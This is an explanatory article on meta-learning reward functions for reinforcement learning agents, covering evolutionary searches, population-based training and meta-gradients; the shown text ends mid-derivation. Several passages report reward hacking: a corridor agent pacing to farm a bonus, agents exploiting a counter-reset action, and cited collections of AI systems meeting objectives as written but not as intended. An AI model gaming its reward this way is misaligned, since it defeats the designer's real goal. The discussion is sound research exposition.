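# Learning the reward function instead of the policy: meta-learning and hierarchical reinforcement learning

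## What it means to learn a reward instead of a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. It then receives a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and in current work it is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Learning means changing θ to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent collects, often with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

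A designer usually fixes the reward function, and the agent stores what it learns in its policy or another component, such as a model of the environment. A smaller line of research puts the learned knowledge in the reward function instead. An outer process tries out reward functions, trains agents on them, and keeps the ones whose agents do well at the real task. The resulting reward function can then be used to train other agents.

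An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end state or a time limit. A lifetime is all of one learner's experience, from a fresh start to the end of training, and it usually contains many episodes. In the grid worlds of *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020), a lifetime lasts 200 episodes in one task and 1,000 in another.

### Two rewards and two loops

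The extrinsic reward defines the task, and the designer uses it to judge the agent. A learned reward is a reward function that an outer learning process produces to train the policy. Many papers call it an intrinsic reward, after the psychologists' term for doing something for its own sake, though a learned reward need not involve curiosity or play. Standard practice uses one reward function both to evaluate the agent and to guide it. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a doctoral thesis, uses a separate function for each purpose.

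The inner loop trains a policy on a given reward. The outer loop changes that reward according to how much extrinsic reward the trained policy earns. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed the search for the best guiding reward as an optimisation problem, with evolutionary fitness as the outer measure. This is the optimal reward problem. In the version of Zheng and colleagues, the learned reward r_η has parameters η, and the learner updates its policy by some rule f that uses this reward:

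θₜ = f(θₜ₋₁, η)

The lifetime return adds up the extrinsic rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, across all episodes of the lifetime:

G_life = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The problem is to find the η that maximises

J(η) = E[ G_life ], with θ₀ ~ Θ and 𝒯 ~ p(𝒯)

Here E is the average over lifetimes. Each lifetime begins with a random initial policy θ₀ drawn from a distribution Θ and a task 𝒯 drawn from p(𝒯), a distribution over the related tasks on which the designer wants good results. The parameters η do not appear in G_life and affect it only through the policy updates, which change the actions and therefore the extrinsic reward. Most of the field's technical difficulty comes from this long chain of effects.

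The objective averages over lifetimes that each start from a random policy, so the reward has to be able to teach a beginner. It also averages over tasks, so the reward has to capture what the tasks have in common and leave the rest to the learner. G_life covers the whole lifetime, so a wasted early episode lowers it, but later episodes can make up the loss if the learner finds out something useful. A related formulation, bilevel reinforcement learning, does not score the whole lifetime. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) evaluates the outer objective at a policy that is already optimal for the inner one, so the speed of learning does not affect the score.

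### A corridor of six cells

A small example illustrates the two loops. A corridor has six cells, numbered 1 to 6. The agent starts each episode in cell 1, and food lies in cell 6. At each step the agent can move left, move right or stay. The only extrinsic reward is 1 for reaching the food, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after ten steps. The agent knows the map but can plan only two steps ahead. It compares all sequences of two actions, discounting the second step by a factor of 0.9, then takes the first action of the best sequence and plans again. It stays where it is unless moving is better.

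If this agent is given the true reward, it never moves. From cell 1, it can get no further than cell 3 in two steps, so every plan is worth 0 and the agent breaks the tie by staying where it is. It faces the same choice at the next step, so a thousand more episodes would not help.

With an added bonus of 0.1 for the first visit to each cell in an episode, and cell 1 already counted as visited, two moves to the right are worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Waiting one step and then moving is worth 0.09, so the agent moves right. The same calculation applies in cells 2 and 3. In cell 4 the food is within range, and two moves right are worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.09. In cell 5, eating at once is worth 1.1 and eating one step later is worth 0.99, so the agent eats on its fifth move.

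The outer loop runs each reward for a lifetime of, say, 20 episodes and counts the food eaten. The true reward scores 0 and the reward with the bonus scores 20. The second agent collected 1.5 units of its own reward per episode, but the outer score doesn't count the bonuses. This matters when a candidate reward is bad. Suppose a third reward gives 2 for every move, whether or not the cell is new. In cell 5, eating ends the episode with 2 + 1 = 3, while a step back and a step forward are worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. The agent therefore moves back and forth, collecting 20 units of its own reward per episode, and scores 0 in the outer loop because it never eats.

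### Why a reward other than the true one can help

An agent can earn more of the extrinsic reward, which is by definition what the designer wants, by pursuing a different reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) explain in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that agents have limits, and that a well-chosen reward compensates for them. In the corridor, the agent still plans only two steps ahead, but the bonus places a reward within those two steps, in the direction of the food.

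The corridor is modeled on Sorg and colleagues' first experiment. A simulated bird lives in a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors and eats worms that appear at the closed ends. The bird learns a model of the grid and plans ahead by a fixed number of steps, from 0 to 9. For each depth, they searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for actions that the bird had not recently taken in its current situation. The mixture made no difference at depth 0, where the bird acts at random whatever its reward, or at depth 8 and above, where it can foresee a meal from anywhere. At the depths in between, the bird ate more worms with the tuned reward, which at some depths helped as much as at least two more steps of planning.

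In a second experiment, the bird could plan without limit but could see a worm only when standing on it. With the true reward it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far less than a bird that moved at random (0.0060). The tuned reward raised this to 0.0745. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked managed 0.1153, so the reward made up for much of the missing memory but not all of it. Sorg and colleagues also tried a standard control problem, swinging up a two-jointed arm, where a reward for the height of the arm's tip helped the learner at every setting except the coarsest.

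Sorg and colleagues conjectured in 2010 that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward other than the extrinsic one. Sorg's reason is that such an agent already behaves in the best possible way under the extrinsic reward, so no other reward can improve on it. "Without limits" is a strong condition that covers knowledge and speed of learning as well as computing power, so an agent that finds the best policy only after a long training period does not meet it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point to a similar claim by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels about evolved preferences. A creature that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants, while one with less understanding does better if it also wants food and sex. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*,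 observe that every practical agent has limits in computation, representation or data. The practical question is therefore how large the gain is, and one should expect it to shrink as learners improve.

Searching for a bonus also takes computation, which the designer could use for deeper planning instead. In the corridor, a planner with a depth of five would reach the food on the true reward alone, but it would compare 243 sequences per step, while the two-step planner compares 9. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) examines this choice. It calls mitigation weak when a better reward merely exists, and strong when an agent that uses part of a fixed computing budget to find the reward beats one that uses all of it on behaviour. Much of the literature shows only weak mitigation, but finding the reward can still be worthwhile if many later learners reuse it.

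Sorg notes that if the set of candidate rewards includes the extrinsic reward, the best candidate cannot do worse than it. This guarantee covers only the best candidate, which an imperfect search may miss. Potential-based shaping, an older technique that adds a fixed bonus of a special form, has a stronger guarantee because it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Two-level reward optimisation, one of twelve families of related methods listed in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), has no such theorem. The pacing agent in the corridor shows what can happen without one.

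### Two senses of "hierarchical"

"Hierarchical" has two meanings in this field, one of which is an inner loop nested in an outer loop. The outer loop runs across many policy updates or whole lifetimes and produces a reward.

In the other sense, the usual one in "hierarchical reinforcement learning", both levels act within a single episode. A high-level policy, the manager, sets a goal every few steps or picks a skill, and a low-level policy, the worker, chooses the actions to carry it out. A reusable skill with its own policy and a rule for when it stops is called an option. In a longer corridor, a manager might set "reach cell 4" as the first goal and "reach cell 8" as the next, and reward the worker for reaching each one. Training then produces a pair of policies, but may not produce a reward function that a new learner could use.

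The two meanings are easy to confuse because in both, one level supplies rewards to another. Singh and colleagues describe two "nested" searches, one for a reward and one for behaviour, but say in the same paper that they do not address hierarchical reinforcement learning. Some designs belong to both categories. In Bratman and colleagues' architecture, a "critic-agent" learns which reward function to give an "actor-agent". It may change its choice at any step, as a manager would in hierarchical reinforcement learning, but its purpose is to find good rewards for a limited planner.

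### Four tests of generalisation

A learned reward is most useful if it still works outside the conditions that produced it. The basic check is a relearning test, in which researchers freeze the reward and use it to train a new policy from scratch. They can make this test harder in four ways.

The mildest change is to keep the tasks and replace the learner, first with a new random policy and then with a different learning algorithm. Zheng and colleagues learned a reward with actor-critic methods, then transferred only that reward to agents trained with Q-learning, a different family of algorithms. The bounded-agent argument gives a reason for caution here, since a reward that makes up for one learner's weakness may not help a learner with a different weakness.

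A learned reward can also transfer when the dynamics or actions change. Suppose the corridor's controls are reversed, so that "left" moves the agent right. A stored policy of pressing "right" in every cell now fails, but the bonus still works because it depends on cells, not buttons. This is the intuition behind the common remark that rewards capture "what" to do and policies "how". In an early test of this kind, Sorg and colleagues tuned three reward weights for a bird in a grid with a dark room in the middle, where it could not tell its position. They then gave the same weights to a bird in a grid where a fan blew it off course. The second bird learned its surroundings from scratch and ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0335 with the true reward and 0.0806 with weights tuned for the fan.

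The third test uses task variations, such as a new goal position, and the fourth uses new task classes. Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, has a benchmark for each, and *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) uses both. ML1 uses one kind of task, such as pressing a button, with 50 variations for training and 50 others for evaluation. ML10 trains on ten kinds of task and evaluates on five others. In the corridor example, moving the food to cell 5 is a task variation, while putting it behind a locked door creates a new task class. In that new class, the bonus for new cells leads the agent only as far as the door.

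A recent experiment suggests how hard it is to learn a reward that works on an unseen task. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) used two grid puzzles to search for a bonus built from four generic events (seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something). New agents then trained on a third puzzle with the task reward plus the frozen bonus. They did better than agents with the task reward alone, but only 4 of 20 solved the puzzle reliably. With an older hand-designed bonus, which on this puzzle specifically rewarded picking up the key and opening the locked door, all 20 did.

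The four tests are only roughly in order of difficulty. A radically different learner can be a harder test than a slightly shifted goal, and two "classes" of task may share most of their structure.

### Who specifies the outer reward?

Somebody still has to write the extrinsic reward, and if it is wrong, the outer loop will find learned rewards that serve the wrong goal. Extrinsic rewards often are wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of AI systems that satisfied their objective as written but not as intended, reports that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a designer's preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. An outer loop also optimises a proxy. In *InterReal* (2026), a framework for teaching robots to handle objects, an outer learner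 tunes the rewards of the inner one, but the researchers first had to choose the outer learner's own reward. They chose the change in tracking error and call this design decision "crucial".

The objection is correct about values, as the founders of the approach concede, but the optimal reward problem is about guiding the agent. Sorg assumes that designers know what they want and sets aside the problem of eliciting their preferences. Bratman and colleagues likewise distinguish their work from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from human behaviour.

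Guidance is still useful, because a reward used only to evaluate behaviour can be much simpler than one that must also guide learning. "Food eaten" is easy to state and check, but it was useless for guiding learning in the corridor. How much labour this saves depends on the method. Pappalardo and colleagues tested their learned rewards with only sparse signals of success or failure, but their outer loop relied on detailed hand-designed rewards for the training tasks. The designer still had to do this work, but did it at an earlier stage, where many later learners could benefit from it.

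The outer loop can also reject a bad learned reward, as it rejected the one that made the agent pace, but only if the flaw shows up in the lifetimes it scores. Metoyer tested this after the search was over by giving new agents an extra action that reset the internal counters behind the bonus, so that taking this action triggered the bonus immediately. Average success over training on one of the original puzzles fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents with no bonus. The reset action was not available during the search, so the search could not select for rewards that resist it. The experiment did not test whether a search that included the action would have found such a reward.

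## Finding rewards by search and evolution

The simplest outer loop treats the learner as a black box. It generates a reward function, trains a policy on it, measures the extrinsic reward that the policy earns, and uses this score to choose the next reward function. Candidates can come from a grid of values, from random changes to the best earlier ones or, in recent work, from a language model. Because the outer loop uses only the final score from the inner loop, it works with any learner and any kind of reward function, including a computer program, which has no derivative.

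The price of this generality is computation, because every score requires at least one training run:

cost = candidates × training runs per candidate × steps per training run

One run per candidate is often too few, because random variation in the starting policy or the environment affects the score. The best of several thousand noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck, so new runs are needed to estimate the winner's quality fairly.

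The number of candidate rewards grows quickly with the number of adjustable values. If the reward in the six-cell corridor gives each cell its own value, chosen from 21 levels between −1 and 1, there are 21⁶, or about 86 million, possible rewards. Trying each one once, with 20 episodes of up to ten steps, would take up to 17 billion steps, even though the solution is just to walk right five times. Researchers have found several ways to reduce this total, but some of them make it hard to tell how much of the result is due to the reward.

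### Exhaustive search in small worlds

The idea of evolving rewards is older than the optimal reward problem. In 2009, Singh and colleagues cited work by Ackley and Littman from 1991. In 2010, they described a study by Elfwing and others, which used a genetic algorithm to tune shaping rewards, as the closest to their own. In their own experiments, Singh and colleagues kept the worlds small and tried every reward on a coarse grid of values, because they wanted to see what the best rewards looked like.

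The first of these worlds, Hungry-Thirsty, is a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and these locations differ between lifetimes but stay fixed within one. Eating removes hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to the agent's fitness, the extrinsic score here. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but eating fails when the agent is thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent lives for 75,000 steps and learns by Q-learning, keeping a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each state.

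Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The best one gives −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, 1.0 when it is only thirsty, and 0.5 when it is neither. The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the 0.04 gap between the first two values matters most. It acts as a penalty for thirst. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included such a penalty, and performance was highest when the penalty was 0.04. With some other rewards, the agent was free of thirst far more often but ate too little.

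The winning reward makes water worth seeking but doesn't specify its location, so each learner still has to find the right corner.

In the second world, Boxes, the food is inside two closed boxes in the corners of the same grid. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step and then opens fully. The food escapes once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat during the half-open step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The search covered 54,000 reward functions based on hunger and the state of the boxes. In one version of the experiment, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so nothing the agent did in that time could increase its fitness.

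The best reward for this version gives −0.05 in most hungry states but only −0.01 when a box is half-open, which makes opening boxes mildly attractive in itself. Agents with this reward practised opening boxes during the first half, when there was no food, and ate at a nearly constant rate once food appeared. Agents with the best reward based only on eating had to learn about the boxes at that point. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed. The agents that had practised walked back and forth between the two boxes, which yields more food because the trip takes less time than an average wait.

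These rewards work partly because of how they interact with the learner. Even the best eating-only reward gives a small negative value for hunger. The Q-learning table starts near zero, so when ordinary steps give a negative reward, every untried action looks better than the ones already tried, and the agent explores. A version with zero for hunger did much worse. A learner that starts with different estimates, or explores in another way, might gain nothing from the negative value.

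In 2010 Singh and colleagues also searched for the two reward weights of the worm-eating bird, in the version where the bird sees a worm only when standing on it. Only the ratio of the weights affects this bird's behaviour, so they needed to search only the points on a circle. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for actions the bird had not recently taken.

All these searches included a relearning test, because every lifetime began with an untrained learner and only the reward passed from one lifetime to the next. However, the tests covered only the kinds of world used in the search. Boxes has six possible layouts, and the winning reward's score comes from those same six. The searches also took a lot of computation for such small worlds. The published averages are based on 200 lifetimes per reward. At that number, testing 54,000 rewards with 20,000 steps per lifetime takes 216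 billion steps for a single setting of the learning and exploration rates, and the researchers also varied those rates.

### Tuning the weights of a hand-written reward

A search takes less computation if the designer supplies most of the reward and leaves only a few numbers to be found. Robotics researchers often write rewards as weighted sums of terms, such as progress, energy use and collisions, and adjust the weights by hand. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, automated that adjustment for a wheeled robot that steers by laser range readings. For driving to a goal, their reward has six terms: a fixed penalty per step, the distance to the goal, collisions, turning speed, the distance to the nearest obstacle, and arrival. The extrinsic reward is whether the robot arrives. An optimiser uses the results of all finished trials to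 choose weights between 0 and 1, and many trials run in parallel.

Chiang and colleagues froze the best reward weights and trained new networks of various sizes from scratch, which is a mild relearning test with a new learner on the same task. However, they picked the best network by its total learned reward rather than by how often the robot arrived, so any flaw in the reward could also have affected the choice of network. They trained the policies in a simulated space of 23 by 18 metres without moving obstacles, then tested them in simulations of three real office buildings 7 to 30 times larger. There, the policies succeeded 26% more often than comparison methods at reaching a goal and 23% more often at following a path. Only the policies were transferred to the new buildings, not the reward, so these figures measure how well the policies generalise.

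Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to four movement tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using two standard learning algorithms, SAC and PPO. They searched for new weights for the terms of each task's standard reward and scored the resulting policies on simple outcomes such as distance travelled. They call the method evolutionary, but a Gaussian-process bandit proposed the weights. This is a statistical model that uses the finished trials to predict which untried weights will score well. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. With SAC, each agent trained for 2 million steps, so a search could take up to 2 billion steps.

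The most useful comparison was with a search over learning settings, such as the learning rate, that had the same budget and kept the standard reward. On Humanoid, the most complex task, the reward search with SAC beat the settings search by 489% in distance travelled. It also won on the other three tasks with SAC, by smaller margins, but with PPO it won on only two of the four. Both searches keep the best of many runs, so both benefit from lucky runs. The 489% gain is for the best policy found during the search, and does not measure how well a new agent would learn from the winning reward weights.

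The experiments also show how much the result depends on the outer score. For the standing-up task, Faust and colleagues ran one search with height as the outer score and another with the standard reward. In the first, the body rose steadily to just above a kneeling position, while in the second it repeatedly jumped and fell.

### Searching for a curiosity program

The weights in a walking robot's reward don't apply in a maze, where there are no joints or torso. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) searched over short programs instead of numbers to find rewards that could transfer between such different environments. Each program takes the agent's experience as input and outputs an intrinsic reward iₜ at every step. The building blocks include neural networks, memory buffers, distance measures and losses to minimise. They adapt to their inputs, so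 the same program uses an image-processing network for pixels and an ordinary network for joint angles.

Researchers had already invented several curiosity rewards by hand, and some of them, such as random network distillation, can be written in this language. In random network distillation, one network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The reward is the second network's error, which is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as the agent revisits them.

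Alet and colleagues limited programs to seven operations. After removing duplicates and programs whose losses a network could minimise without looking at the data, they had about 52,000 left. To reduce the compute needed for testing, they ran the search in a grid room that the agent sees as an image, with lifetimes of only 2,500 steps, and stopped runs that fell clearly behind the leaders. They also predicted each program's score from the operations it contained, and usually tested the most promising programs first. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the true scores, but the researchers estimated that this was enough to find 88% of the top 1% of programs after testing half of the total. The search tried 26,000 programs in 13 GPU-days. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, classifies the method as genetic programming, but Alet and colleagues describe no mutation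 or recombination of programs, only a list of candidates and a rule for choosing the next one.

The score in this phase was the number of different cells the agent visited during its lifetime, so the search selected for exploration rather than success at a task. Only about 0.5% of the programs did significantly better than the rest. Thirteen of the top 16 were variants of a five-operation program that the researchers named FAST. It trains a network to predict the agent's action from the state that follows, then runs the network on the states before and after each step. The reward is the difference between the two predictions, so it is high when the agent moves between states that the network associates with different actions. The other three were variants of a more complicated program that the researchers had trouble understanding.

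To use such a program on a real task, the agent also needs a formula that combines the intrinsic reward with the task's own reward rₜ. A second search, among 2,500 formulas in a simulated moon-landing task, produced

r̂ₜ = [ (1 + iₜ − t/T) · iₜ + (t/T) · rₜ ] / (1 + iₜ)

where t is the current step and T the length of the lifetime. At t = 0 the formula gives exactly iₜ. At t = T, if iₜ is small, it gives approximately rₜ. The agent therefore begins with pure curiosity and gradually shifts to the task.

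The transfer tests trained new PPO agents in other environments. More than 90% of the programs that explored the grid room well also did well on the moon-landing task and on acrobot, a two-jointed arm that the agent must swing up. The top 16 programs were then tested on two simulated walking bodies, ant and hopper, with lifetimes of 500,000 steps. The ranges below are one standard deviation around the mean reward per episode.

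| Source of the intrinsic reward | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random noise | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by the search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published curiosity algorithms | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

This tested relearning across very different environments, and the programs passed. Only the program text and the combining formula carried over, while the policy and the networks inside the program started again from random weights. The moon-landing task is a less independent test than the others because the formula came from there. All the learners also used PPO.

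The weak baselines were weaker than they may appear because every agent used the same combining formula. With an intrinsic reward of zero, the formula reduces to (t/T) · rₜ, so the agent without curiosity trained on a task reward whose weight started at zero and reached its full value only at the end of the agent's lifetime. The results show that the discovered programs are about as good as human designs under this formula, but not how they would compare with ordinary PPO given the full task reward from the start.

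### Thirty agents that play capture the flag

All the searches so far train a new learner for each candidate, which is practical only when training is short. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a game in which one agent trains for 2 billion steps, so they let the rewards evolve while the agents were still learning. Their DeepMind study, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, was later published in *Science*.

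The game is a version of Quake III Arena in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. Each match lasts five minutes, or 4,500 agent steps, on a newly generated map. The agents see only the pixels on their screen and the points they score. The extrinsic reward is winning, which gives one piece of information per match, and agents trained on this signal alone learned nothing.

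Each agent therefore has its own learned reward, with one value for each of 13 events. The researchers chose the sign of every value at the start and drew its size at random between 0.1 and 10. The table below also gives the original game's default points, which some control agents used as their reward.

| Event | Starting sign | Default points |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
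| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returns the flag | + | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent with the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent without the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
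| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents return their flag | − | 0 |

For agent p, with policy πₚ, reward table wₚ and learning settings φₚ, the two objectives are

J_inner(πₚ | wₚ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ wₚ(ρₚ,ₜ) ]

J_outer(wₚ, φₚ) = P( the team of πₚ wins )

Here ρₚ,ₜ is the event agent p registers at step t, and wₚ(ρₚ,ₜ) is that event's value in the agent's table. Both objectives average over random maps and over teammates and opponents from the population. The inner loop changes the policy by reinforcement learning to increase J_inner, while the outer loop changes the table and the learning settings to increase J_outer.

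The outer loop uses population-based training. Thirty agents learn at the same time by playing with and against one another, mostly in matches between agents of similar skill. From time to time the system compares one agent with another and uses past results to estimate the chance that a team of the first would beat a team of the second. If this chance is below 70%, the losing agent copies the better agent's policy, reward table and learning settings. Each copied number then has a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%. The agent plays at least 1,000 games before the next change.

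This saves a lot of compute. The whole population uses about 60 billion steps, as many as 30 ordinary training runs, and tests a long succession of reward tables. But after the first round, no table is tested on an untrained policy, and a table that appears late in training is scored using a policy that many earlier tables have already shaped. Jaderberg and colleagues also describe the method as greedy. It can replace a table that would help only after a very long time with one that helps within the next thousand games.

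The population learns something closer to a schedule of rewards than to a single reward function. Early in training, the agents' reward tables put a large value on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this value fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture roughly doubled. The agents' behaviour changed in a similar direction, with more defence of the home base towards the end. Copying only the final table would lose the early part of this schedule, and nobody in the study trained a new agent on it.

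### The matches against people

The researchers held a tournament with 40 people experienced in first-person games. The people and the trained agents played in mixed teams on maps that neither had seen. Teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. A person paired with an agent had a 5% chance of beating two agents.

Two professional games testers then practised against a fixed pair of agents. On a single complicated map, they worked out the agents' preferred routes and could win consistently after six hours. When the maps changed with every game, as they had in the agents' training, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3% even after twelve hours of practice.

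Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and more accurate tagging. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48%. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level without retraining them, the agents still won more often than people did. All of these tests used finished policies, so they show that the policies cope with new maps and teammates but give no direct evidence on whether the reward tables would work for another learner.

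### What the ablations isolate

The full agent differs from a standard one in three main ways. It learns in a population, its reward is evolved, and its network works on two timescales. One part of the network updates at every step, while a slower part updates only every few steps and predicts what the fast part will do. The slow part sets no goals and gives no rewards, so it is not a manager in the hierarchical reinforcement learning sense. To separate the effects, Jaderberg and colleagues trained versions without some of these elements. The clearest figures come from fetch, a simpler game that is capture the flag without opponents. None of the agents below had trained on it.

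| Agent | Population | Evolved reward | Two timescales | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with default points | no | no | no | 9 |
| Population with default points | yes | no | no | 14 |
| Evolved reward, one timescale | yes | yes | no | 23 |
| Full agent | yes | yes | yes | 37 |

The increase from 14 to 23 flags comes closest to isolating the effect of the learned reward. The two versions use the same population training and network, and differ only in whether the reward is the default points or an evolving table. The increase from 23 to 37 is due to the two-timescale network, so the network contributed more flags in this game than the evolved reward did. No version combines that network with the default points, so it is unclear whether the evolved reward would help the full agent by the same amount.

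Even the cleaner comparison changes more than whether the rewards evolve. The default points ignore seven of the 13 events, while the evolved tables start with a value for every event, and a person chose the sign of each value. Using thirty different tables may also have produced more varied opponents to learn from. Some of the gain from 14 to 23 could therefore come from fuller or more diverse rewards rather than from evolution. The study did not include a population that kept its random starting tables throughout, which would have measured this effect.

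### A reward tuned on scores alone

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same shortcut of inherited policies to a different problem, in which a developer can train an agent in one environment but can only receive scores from others. In the paper's example, the agent looks for weaknesses in computer networks. The developer trains it on an open test network, while a client runs it on a private copy of the real one and reports only a score. A black-box outer loop can work with that score alone, but ordinary reinforcement learning cannot use it directly because it needs the individual states, actions and rewards.

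Their method, GERS, adds a weighted sum to the task's reward:

r̂_ν(s, a) = r(s, a) + ν · φ(s, a)

The vector φ(s, a) contains the normalised state and action values, such as joint angles and motor forces, and ν contains a weight between −5 and 5 for each value. The inner loop trains a policy with PPO on r̂_ν in the training environment. The outer loop searches for the ν whose policy achieves the highest original reward r in the validation environments.

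The search over ν uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy for continuous parameters. In each generation, it draws candidates from a normal distribution around a central guess and ranks them by score. It then moves the centre towards the better candidates and stretches the distribution in the directions that have led to improvement. Because CMA-ES uses only the ranking, errors in the scores affect the search only if they change the order of the candidates.

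Usaratniwart and colleagues tested GERS on four MuJoCo tasks: balancing a pendulum on a cart, and moving forward as a one-legged hopper, a two-legged half-cheetah or a four-legged ant. Training always used the default physics. The 25 validation environments varied two physical properties, such as body mass and floor friction, from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. The test used another 100 environments from the same range. A PPO agent first trained for 30 million steps on the original reward. CMA-ES then ran for up to 100 generations of 60 candidates, each trained for 81,920 steps, for a total of up to about 490 million steps.

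The researchers compared GERS with the initial PPO agent and with domain randomisation, a standard technique that trains one policy across many variants of an environment. It had full access to the training environment and the 25 validation environments, and trained for 50 million steps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the test return over five runs.

| Task | PPO | Domain randomisation | GERS |
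|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 527 ± 83 | 907 ± 39 | 927 ± 49 |
| Hopper | 622 ± 125 | 1,260 ± 298 | 1,674 ± 177 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 ± 1,462 | 4,956 ± 1,759 | 3,992 ± 619 |
| Ant | 2,155 ± 456 | 2,741 ± 511 | 2,566 ± 373 |

GERS had a higher mean return than plain PPO on every task. It did better than domain randomisation on two tasks and worse on the other two. It used less information than domain randomisation but about ten times as many training steps. In tests with physics outside the original range, the GERS policies mostly still worked when one property was extreme, but their returns fell sharply when both were.

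The paper reports that none of the differences is statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, but with only five runs per method, no result could have been. Ten results can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest p-value the test can give is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. GERS reached the minimum of 0.0079 against PPO on the pendulum and the hopper, which means that its worst run beat PPO's best run on both tasks. The improvement on those two tasks is probably real.

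It is much less certain that the reward caused the improvement. Training 60 candidates from scratch in every generation would take too much computation, so each candidate starts from the policy that scored best in the previous generation. After 100 generations, the final policy is the product of 100 rounds of selection on validation score. Training is noisy, and some policies in each generation will cope better with changed physics by chance. Repeated selection could accumulate these differences even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose the missing control, which would run the same procedure with the original reward throughout.

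GERS outputs both a policy and a set of reward weights, but all the test scores measure the policy. The study never used the final weights to train a new policy from scratch. They might not train one well, because the search chose them for how much they could improve an already competent policy in 81,920 steps. They may not be the best weights even for that purpose, since CMA-ES did not converge. The researchers attribute this mainly to training runs that were too short to rank the candidates correctly. To test the weights, a new PPO agent could train on the default physics with the weights frozen, then face the same 100 test environments. At 30 million steps, the length of the original PPO training, each run would take about 6% of the compute used by the search.

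## Learning a reward by differentiating through the policy update

Black-box search gets one score from each training run. A neural network that computes rewards may have thousands of parameters, and a single score doesn't show which ones to change. If the reward and the policy are both differentiable, the outer loop can instead use the meta-gradient, which is the derivative of the policy's later extrinsic return with respect to the reward's parameters η, taken through the policy update. The meta-gradient gives a direction of improvement for every parameter, and the outer loop can use it after a single policy update instead of a whole training run.

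### The chain rule in a two-action example

Let J_in(θ, η) be the expected return of the policy under the learned reward. One step of gradient ascent with step size α changes the policy's parameters from θ to

θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_in(θ, η)

The new parameters depend on η because the learned reward determined the step. The outer loop then looks at J_ex(θ′), the expected extrinsic return of the updated policy. Since η affects this return only through θ′, the chain rule gives

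dJ_ex/dη = (dJ_ex/dθ′) × (dθ′/dη)

The factor dJ_ex/dθ′ is an ordinary policy gradient on the extrinsic reward. The factor dθ′/dη measures how a small change in the learned reward would have changed the update. The outer loop moves η in the direction of their product, with its own step size β.

Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between actions A and B. It picks A with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A truly pays 1 and B pays nothing, while the learned reward gives η for A and nothing for B. Then J_in = ησ(θ) and J_ex = σ(θ). Let θ = 0, η = 0 and α = 1. The slope of σ at 0 is 0.25, so

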